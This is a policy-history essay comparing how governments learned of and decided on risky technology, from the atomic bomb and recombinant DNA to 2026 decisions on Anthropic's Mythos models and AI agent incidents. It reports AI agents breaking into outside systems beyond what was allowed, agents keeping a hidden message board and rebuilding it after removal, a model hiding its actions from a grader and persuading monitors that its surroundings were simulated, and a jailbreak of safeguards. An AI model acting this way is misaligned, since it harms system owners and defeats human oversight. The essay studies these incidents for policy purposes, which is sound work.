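The government owned, funded and directed the Manhattan Project, which Aschenbrenner takes as a model for AI. Groves answered to Stimson, who answered to the president. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that private companies do most AI development with very little government oversight. DuPont's president had much less to bargain with in 1945 than OpenBrain's leaders do, so the absence of executives from the Interim Committee is weak evidence of whether AI executives would get a vote.

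The problem of a new president is a closer parallel to the AI scenarios. Truman waited 13 days for a full briefing on the bomb, about a ninth of the time between Roosevelt's death and Hiroshima. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress reaches 50 times the ordinary pace in September 2027, so the same wait would cover about 21 months of ordinary research. Even if a lab had told the previous president everything, the new one might still need to start from the beginning.

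Truman also depended on advice from people with a stake in the project, as a president briefed by an AI lab would. Bush and Conant helped to run the research and then advised on its use, and the four scientists who rejected a demonstration had spent years building the bomb. The British had given Roosevelt a second opinion on whether a bomb would work, but Truman had no such outside group to advise him on how to use it. Unlike Agent-5 in the race ending, however, the bomb could not mislead the people who inspected it.

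Government ownership did not solve these problems in 1945. The executive branch's own secrecy rules shut out Truman, Congress and the dissenting scientists. A government that nationalised the AI labs could repeat this unless it planned otherwise. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is desirable, but proposes giving its technical staff a protected way to dissent, which the Chicago scientists lacked. Its board would have binding authority under an act of Congress, unlike the Interim Committee.

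## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1978

The biologists who first worried about gene splicing warned the public before it had hurt anyone, unlike the physicists who built the atomic bomb in secret. Scientists usually put the spliced, or recombinant, DNA into a bacterium that can copy it. Biologists feared that such a bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread a toxin, resistance to antibiotics or cancer.

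### From a conference vote to federal rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of his students mentioned the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about it, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson had first-hand knowledge of the controversy because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

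In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the remaining participants voted to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish it. Singer and Söll (1973) warned the academy that some of the new molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested that it set up a committee to study the problem. *Science* printed a version of the letter on 21 September, 98 days after the conference ended.

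The federal agencies that funded the research learned about the danger almost immediately. Singer worked at the NIH, so at least one government employee knew as soon as anyone did. The academy asked Berg to lead the study, and when he and six colleagues met in April 1974, an official from the National Science Foundation, another federal funder, attended as an observer.

Berg's group announced its conclusions at a press conference on 18 July 1974, and *Science* published them eight days later in a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself independently. The group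 also asked the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

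The NIH established its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October, 81 days after the press conference. The international meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, and most of them agreed that the research should resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. People at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also required bacteria or viruses that would grow poorly outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, were still to be postponed.

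Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed Berg's letter seven months earlier. Watson wanted to end the halt without such detailed restrictions, and Cohen objected to approving the statement without seeing its final wording.

The NIH committee met for the first time immediately after the conference and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. On 23 June 1976, three years after the vote in New Hampshire, the NIH replaced it with stricter guidelines (NIH 1976). This delay did little harm, because the scientists had already stopped the experiments that worried them most, which gave the government more time to act. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain lets Agent-4 keep working while the Oversight Committee debates whether to stop it.

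### Cambridge takes its own decision

Until 1976, molecular biologists made most of the important choices, although the NIH consulted experts in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment before issuing its guidelines. Then Harvard University announced plans for a laboratory to do some of the riskier work, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing, which took place the day the NIH released the guidelines. In the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room are laypeople who don't know the abbreviations. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments at the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

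The council also created a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976). He decided against a panel of experts because they disagreed with one another, and he doubted he could find any who hadn't already made up their minds. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, since the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Instead he picked local residents, among them a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. On OpenBrain's Oversight Committee, by contrast, the company's leaders vote on whether to stop using their own model.

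The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci still wanted to extend the ban by 90 days, but the council settled on 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*.

On 7 February 1977 the Cambridge City Council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. Unlike the NIH guidelines, it covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Each institution's safety committee had to include an outside community representative. The city could fine violators $200 a day or close their laboratories, and it banned the most hazardous experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the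 Genes* calls the ordinance the first American law to regulate the research. Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate their universities.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a small committee makes the decisive choice. Because the scientists had published their concerns, the Cambridge city council could reopen a question that the scientists and the NIH thought they had settled. But the residents of Cambridge came to nearly the same conclusion as the experts. Their involvement changed what the rules required less than it changed who had to obey the rules and, probably, how much people trusted the rules.

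### Congress, the advisory committee and private firms

Congress had years of warning about recombinant DNA but passed no law to regulate it. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describes bills that ranged from licensing laboratories to halting all the research until the risks had been assessed. Four committees held extensive hearings in 1977. One bill in each chamber got through its committees, but neither reached a floor vote. In 1980 Senator Stevenson introduced a bill that would have required anyone not covered by the guidelines, including private companies, to report their genetic engineering work to the health secretary. Congress took no action on it. *AI 2027* attributes Congress's inaction in its scenario partly to poor information, but legislators had plenty of information about recombinant DNA.

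The NIH's committee gradually became less exclusive. Revised guidelines that took effect in December 1978 required the NIH to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public. A week later the committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists. It still only advised the NIH director, who made the final decision. Company leaders had no role comparable to the one they play in the AI stories. A few scientists from firms such as General Electric and the drug company G. D. Searle had attended Asilomar, but as individual experts.

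The NIH's power came from its funding, so its guidelines applied at first only to research it supported. Other federal agencies later imposed them on the scientists they funded. The Commerce Department's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* confirmed that the guidelines had no legal effect on private research. Most companies complied anyway, according to Johnson, and around 1980 Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting plans for review. The committee then had to decide whether to close its meetings to protect trade secrets.

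Academics who broke the rules had more to lose than firms with no federal funding, because the NIH could restrict their grants. It penalised Martin Cline of UCLA this way after he tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients in 1980.

### Did the scientists keep control?

Critics accused the organisers of Asilomar of defining the problem so narrowly that only molecular biologists could solve it. Berg and colleagues wrote that the main question was whether to end the halt and, if so, how to do the work with minimal risk. This left out whether scientists should alter organisms this way at all, and who should decide. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems in the longer term, but concentrated on laboratory safety.

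The organisers also kept tight control of the meeting. Berg drew up the final invitation list, and the 16 journalists who attended had to agree to publish nothing until it was over. Science for the People, an activist group that included several biologists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The group wanted the halt to continue until the public had more of a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. On the last evening, lawyers warned the participants about lawsuits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, the warnings made them more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had started.

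Even among scientists the range of expertise was narrow. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, complained that hardly anyone there had experience with dangerous microbes, and called the participants "innocents abroad". Others worried about conflicts of interest. One critic, in the record of U.S. House of Representatives hearings published as *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), argued that researchers could hardly trust themselves to be altruistic about their own work, so review committees needed people from other fields. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later suggested that the organisers could have sought participants from groups concerned with the environment and workers' health, but he conceded that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues.

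LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, defended the scientists in his foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir. He agreed that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting only partly public. But nobody in 1973 or 1975 could estimate the risks with any confidence, and he thought caution was reasonable. Within about 18 months, the scientists had gone from a first warning to rules that laboratories could follow. He estimated that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most, and believed it made the public more willing to trust scientists in future.

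The rules proved workable but hard to relax. The first guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them, and by 1978 many scientists considered them unnecessarily strict. In 1981 the NIH exempted experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. The feared epidemics never came, possibly because the precautions worked, but most biologists concluded that they had overestimated the danger. The case therefore shows that a warning can come early, but not that this one would have come early enough to prevent a real disaster.

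The scientists did try to keep control, as their critics say, but they kept it for only about two years. By publishing their fears, the scientists gave the residents of Cambridge the information to challenge them.

### Why the biologists spoke up

Scientists in the 1970s gained credit for a discovery by publishing it with enough evidence for others to check it. Cohen had reportedly made Boyer promise not to discuss their joint work at the New Hampshire conference, but Boyer did anyway. Frontier AI labs also publish research, including some accounts of their models' failures. But they earn most of their money from products, and publishing the methods behind their best models would help competitors. This condition for early disclosure therefore holds only partly for them, and least for models they use internally.

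The government was involved early because federal agencies paid for most of the research. Their staff attended the meetings, and the agencies could attach safety rules to their grants. Frontier AI labs get most of their money from private investors and customers. The government can still attach conditions to its contracts, as the White House does with OpenBrain, but a lab can turn down a contract more easily than a university biologist could have turned down NIH funding.

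The biologists competed fiercely for discoveries, but in 1973 they had almost nothing to sell. That changed within a few years. The NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) considered who should own inventions made with federal money, and Stanford and the University of California later held a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique. If the discovery had come in the 1980s, the people who made it would have had more reason to keep quiet. Berg could ask every laboratory in the world to stop because each would lose little from a few months' delay as long as the others stopped too. Commercial rivalry among frontier AI labs is already intense. A lab that stopped alone could lose customers and investors, so it would need some way to check that its rivals had stopped as well.

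The research was also free of military secrecy. Five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar, and a 1972 treaty had already banned the development of biological weapons. Most AI research is unclassified too, but governments see it as a source of military power, and some labs work for defence agencies. A project like the one Aschenbrenner predicts would bring much more of the research under secrecy rules. Of the four conditions, freedom from military secrecy and the habit of publishing partly survive at frontier labs, while public funding and weak commercial rivalry are mostly absent.

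Even if all four held, AI researchers might find it harder to give a similar warning. The biologists worried about a technique that any good laboratory could use, so scientists who had never worked with Boyer could recognise the danger from his talk. In *AI 2027*, the most important evidence concerns the goals of one model, and only people inside OpenBrain can examine it.

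## Claude Mythos and White House decisions on model release in 2026

At first, only people inside Anthropic could see how dangerous its model Claude Mythos Preview might be. By April 2026, Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. The White House then spent months working out who could use Mythos and the models that followed it.

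### When officials heard

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos from 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment, which it had never done before, because signs of unusual ability during training had worried it. Testing then showed a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. The exact date of that discovery isn't clear, but it must have come some weeks before the public announcement on 7 April, because Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had already used Mythos to find flaws for several weeks.

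The public got its first hint in late March, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft of the announcement. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* puts the leak about two weeks before the launch. On 29 March Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos would make large cyberattacks more likely in 2026. That date comes from The Western Journal's *Devastating Bioweapons, Massive Cyber Attacks*, a weak, second-hand source for the Axios report.

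Anthropic told Platformer that before the launch it had briefed senior officials, including some at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI* attributes the same claim to a company official, so both accounts come from Anthropic. Other evidence suggests that senior officials were concerned before the launch. According to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call the week before with the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. People familiar with the call said the group discussed what to do if AI started to favour attackers over defenders.

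If Anthropic recognised the danger on 24 February and officials first heard about it on 29 March, the delay was 33 days. The real delay was probably shorter, because testing took time and Axios described warnings already under way. The public announcement came 42 days after internal use began. It's unclear whether Anthropic told officials before the leak. If it didn't, it may have briefed them partly because it had lost control of the timing. A legal deadline for reporting incidents probably wouldn't have helped, because a new ability is not an incident.

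Some private companies were using Mythos before most of the government could. By 7 April, many of Anthropic's launch partners, which include Amazon, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, had been using it for several weeks. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA got full access only around 10 June, about nine weeks after the announcement. The agency was also poorly placed to act on an early warning, since its acting director had told a House committee on 25 March that about 60% of its employees were furloughed or otherwise unable to work because of a partial government shutdown. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders in other agencies were still complaining in June that the White House had given them no clear direction on Mythos.

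### The first response

One senior official called the arrival of Mythos a "red flashing light", and others held urgent calls around the clock for days, according to unnamed officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) summarises the Journal's report. Bessent feared that AI-assisted attacks could destabilise the banks. He and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, convened a meeting on the day of the announcement. A week later, the White House budget office told cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards to let them use a version of the model.

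The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the same time. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge had blocked the designation in March. In April, Platformer reported that Anthropic had offered to help officials evaluate Mythos, but that it wasn't clear whether they had accepted.

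Intelligence agencies eventually tested the model with Anthropic. An unnamed official told reporters that it had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had claimed at a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that finding a weakness that quickly doesn't mean the model could also exploit it.

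The first government decision that seems to have changed Anthropic's plans came in late April. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos, and the company wanted to add roughly 70 more. Officials objected on security grounds, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. The officials did not issue an order, but Anthropic later submitted a list of recipients for them to review. If an informal veto counts as an effective decision, the decision lag was about a month.

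### The executive order

President Donald Trump planned to sign an order on testing frontier models at a ceremony on 21 May, to which the White House had invited top AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Hours beforehand, he called off the signing, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of the text. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, and from other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The reversal angered Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who then pushed Trump to sign a reduced version.

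Trump signed the executive order privately on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony and 65 days after the Axios report. The biggest change cut the government's time with a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, described the rest as substantially the same. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and Vance's former counsel, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war".

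The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, sets up a voluntary process in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners".
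3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Officials had 60 days to design the process, so nothing changed immediately. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models. But the law firm Ropes & Gray called it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

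As in *AI 2027*, people from the tech industry clearly had some influence over the president. But they used it by phone, without a vote, and got a 12-day delay and a shorter review.

### Was the suspension of Claude Fable 5 a government act?

Around 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later both models were offline, although the government had ordered a restriction rather than a general shutdown.

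At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, which restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied.

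Officials had decided to ask Trump to authorise the export controls, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, citing two unnamed White House officials. The Commerce Department issues such controls, but its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had been largely sidelined from the debate over Mythos. Anthropic's leaders had no part in the decision, but Amazon's leaders influenced it, because the company had told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with officials about it, according to a person close to the White House cited in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

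The two sides disagree about what went wrong. Officials said they had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then found that about 50 more already had it. They said Anthropic took days to name the extra recipients, one of which was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Sacks claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld any partner's name and said it had quickly cut off the South Korean firm.

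Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific reason, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a similar argument in a letter asking the administration to lift the directive, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

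One official accused Anthropic of ignoring the voluntary testing process in the new executive order. The complaint is weak because the process didn't exist yet. Anthropic also said it had worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards.

The administration began to relax the restrictions two weeks later, on 26 June, by letting some American companies use Mythos, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). By 1 July it had cleared both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a cyber review, according to *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026).

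Officials with an existing legal power could therefore stop a major product within days of its release, far faster than they could agree on a voluntary procedure. But that power was poorly suited to the problem, because a rule about nationality also took the model away from American defenders and did nothing to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds.

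### GPT-5.6 and the approval of customers

On 24 June, 12 days after the directive, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release on 26 June.

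Stan describes this as the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The April objection to expanding access to Mythos was similar, but partners already had that model. The request was not an order, so OpenAI could in theory have refused, but what had happened to Anthropic gave it a strong reason to agree.

By mid-July, both Anthropic's partner list for Mythos and OpenAI's list for Daybreak, a similar programme, needed government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that companies wanting to join had trouble understanding the system.

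This case partly contradicts the claim that officials and executives decide together. The June order called for them to choose the partners jointly, a limited form of shared decision-making. If CNBC's sources are right, officials had the final say within six weeks.

### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the order's 60-day deadline. It lets companies submit a frontier model before deployment so that the government can review its cyber capabilities for up to 30 days. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, officials briefed the major AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August and did not plan to publish the details. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September.

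Company leaders at the meeting learned rules that the public couldn't read, but they heard about the framework after it was completed, and nothing suggests that they voted on it. Senate Democrats wrote to the administration asking for a detailed public framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text. The Center for AI Safety warned that a voluntary framework might become mandatory in practice, since the government had already used a supply chain designation and export controls against a lab.

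The administration also had to decide how much allies could know. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. The US government asked labs to withhold unreleased models from the institute, but reversed the request in October. *AI 2027* also depicts the British being kept uninformed, but through a loophole in an agreement rather than a request from the US government.

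### Who decided

| Decision | Who decided | Authority | Part played by company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April: objection to more Mythos users | Unnamed White House officials | Informal pressure | Anthropic proposed the expansion and met with a refusal |
| 21 May: order postponed | Trump | Presidential power | Sacks and tech leaders reportedly phoned him |
| 2 June: order signed | Trump, at the urging of Wiles and Bessent | Presidential power | No reported part in the private signing |
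| 12 June: foreign nationals barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Trump, at the request of officials | Export controls | Amazon reported the jailbreak; Anthropic opposed the order |
| June: GPT-5.6 staggered | Two White House offices asked and OpenAI agreed | A request | OpenAI took part in talks |
| July: approval of partner lists | White House officials, according to unnamed sources | Officially voluntary | The labs submitted lists |
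| August: review framework | Officials from several agencies | The June order | Officials briefed them once it was complete |

A small group made most of these choices. Wiles, Bessent and a few others met almost daily after June, according to Raw Story, but there is no sign that executives belonged to the group. The executives lobbied, reported on a competitor's product and negotiated over their own, but this did not give them the authority that OpenBrain's leaders have on the Oversight Committee.

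The labs also had less bargaining power than OpenBrain. Anthropic gave up its newest product the evening it received the directive. Perhaps it could accept the loss because the directive didn't affect its other models and both sides expected a quick settlement.

### In time for what?

Mythos surprised the government, but officials had time to act, judging by a deadline proposed before the outcome was known. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had about six months before models that anyone can download matched Mythos at finding flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute later gave this estimate some support when it found that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability.

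Stamos's deadline, counted from the announcement, fell in early October. Officials had heard about Mythos by the first week of April, and the June order and directive both came well before the deadline. However, CISA spent about 64 of the roughly 183 days (35%) waiting for full access. By this measure, officials learned of Mythos early enough, and much of the delay came afterwards, inside the government.

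The verdict is less favourable if the danger is what a model does before anyone outside the lab can use it. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for up to 33 days when Axios reported the warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic recorded involved earlier internal versions. In one training episode, the model worked out how to hide its actions from the system grading it, without recording that reasoning in its notes. The main check before wider internal use was Anthropic's own 24-hour review.

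The government's decisions barely affected this kind of use. The June order lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, but the 30-day review comes before a release to partners, and the classified test measures hacking ability, not alignment. The export directive did affect work inside Anthropic by barring foreign employees from two models. It was meant to keep the technology from foreigners, so an American employee could still have used Mythos 5 for any research the company allowed. In August, OpenAI followed its own policy when it stopped internal uses of its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security standards, after its agents had broken into another company.

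Anthropic concluded that Mythos did not cross its threshold for speeding up AI research, which is two years of progress in one, but it held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Under the June order, a model could cross that threshold without triggering a government review if the company kept it in-house.

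## AI agent incidents of 2026 and when governments were told

The White House's review process applies when a lab is ready to share a new model with outsiders. Much of the trouble in 2026 started earlier, during tests and training runs, when agents from several labs got into computer systems without the owners' permission. The damage was mostly small, but the incidents have dates, so they can be used to measure at least some of the delays in information reaching governments, which scenario writers are free to make up.

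### Eighty-three days in Australia

The best-documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws its timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. The defence minister, Richard Marles, later said the portal held aggregate figures and no patient histories, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

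OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of the company's past test and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Detecting the breach took at most 54 of those days, and notifying the agency took at least 29.

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, alerted Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. Agency executives made the first effective decision less than six days after the email, without the prime minister. His office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September. A ministerial aide had suggested briefing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked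 when they were advised".

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. He said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but that investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The flaw had stayed open for 88 days, during which anyone else could have found it.

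Officials also had their own reasons for keeping quiet. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company to say nothing without mutual agreement. An official who learns about an incident from a lab may therefore help control the news about it.

### Who knew when

The table covers nine incidents that were public by mid-October 2026. The visa forms and the police tip involved ordinary web forms, so they were not break-ins. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows the lag as a range.

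| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When a government heard | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: false visa applications to the State Department | August 2025 (19 forms) and May 2026 (one) | Unclear | 8 October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear; over 13 months in total for the first 19 |
| Anthropic: a fourth breach, found late | January 2026 | August | Unclear | 6 to 8 months | Unclear |
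| Anthropic: three breached organisations | From April | 24 July | By 30 July (European Commission) | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 6 days at most |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Probably by early July | By 7 September (European Commission) | Up to 52 days | Unclear; perhaps two months |
| OpenAI: RubyGems, a software registry | May | Unclear | By 18 September, without a formal report | Unclear | Unclear |
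| Google: Gemini security test | May | Unclear | Unclear; public by late September | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 9 July | By 21 July | By 21 July (European Commission) | Up to 12 days | Up to 12 days, including detection |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |

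The Medicare portal, the Philadelphia tip and the earliest of Anthropic's three breaches have usable dates for both delays, from incident to detection and from detection to telling a government. Detection took about 211 of the combined 255 days, or 83%. This counts the Anthropic breach from the end of April and assumes that telling the Commission took the full six days.

In *AI 2027*, the delay instead comes after detection. OpenBrain has evidence against Agent-4 within weeks but keeps it inside the company until somebody leaks it. OpenBrain also has Agent-3 monitor Agent-4 constantly, whereas the real labs mostly reviewed their records months after the incidents.

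Three cases are a small and biased sample. The public record omits incidents that labs find but never disclose, so it makes notification look faster than it is.

### Why the labs did not notice

The evidence was usually in the labs' own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its models they had no internet access, although a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. When it finally searched 141,006 test runs in July, it stopped all its cyber tests on the first day and had identified the three incidents by the second. The two organisations it was able to reach had not noticed the incidents.

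That search still missed some relevant records. Anthropic found the January breach in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this second search found nothing else as serious.

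More automated review may not be enough, because a model's written reasoning can mislead the software that checks it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old incidents, they caught all but the worst one. They missed it because Claude Mythos 5 had argued so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour, so the problem looks solvable for incidents of this kind. It would be harder to solve with a model that was trying to avoid detection, as Agent-4 is.

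Hugging Face's announcement that it had been attacked set off most of the searches. OpenAI publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic began its own review two days later. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while checking its records after the same attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept it private, the Australians might have learned of the breach much later. A confidential report to a regulator would not have warned the other labs in the same way.

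OpenAI had an earlier warning that it did not follow up fully. According to the Center for AI Safety, its agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and on 4 July they caused an outage inside the company. OpenAI revoked the administrator rights the agents had gained, removed their message board, fixed the system and continued training, but the agents built another board within days. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI has since admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

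Five days before the attack, the company knew something that would have interested a government. But the outage had affected only OpenAI, and reporting laws tend to leave out near misses like this one.

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This counts against the claim that governments get information late, because a government body discovered the behaviour itself, though it could do so only because it had access to the model.

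### When the company did know

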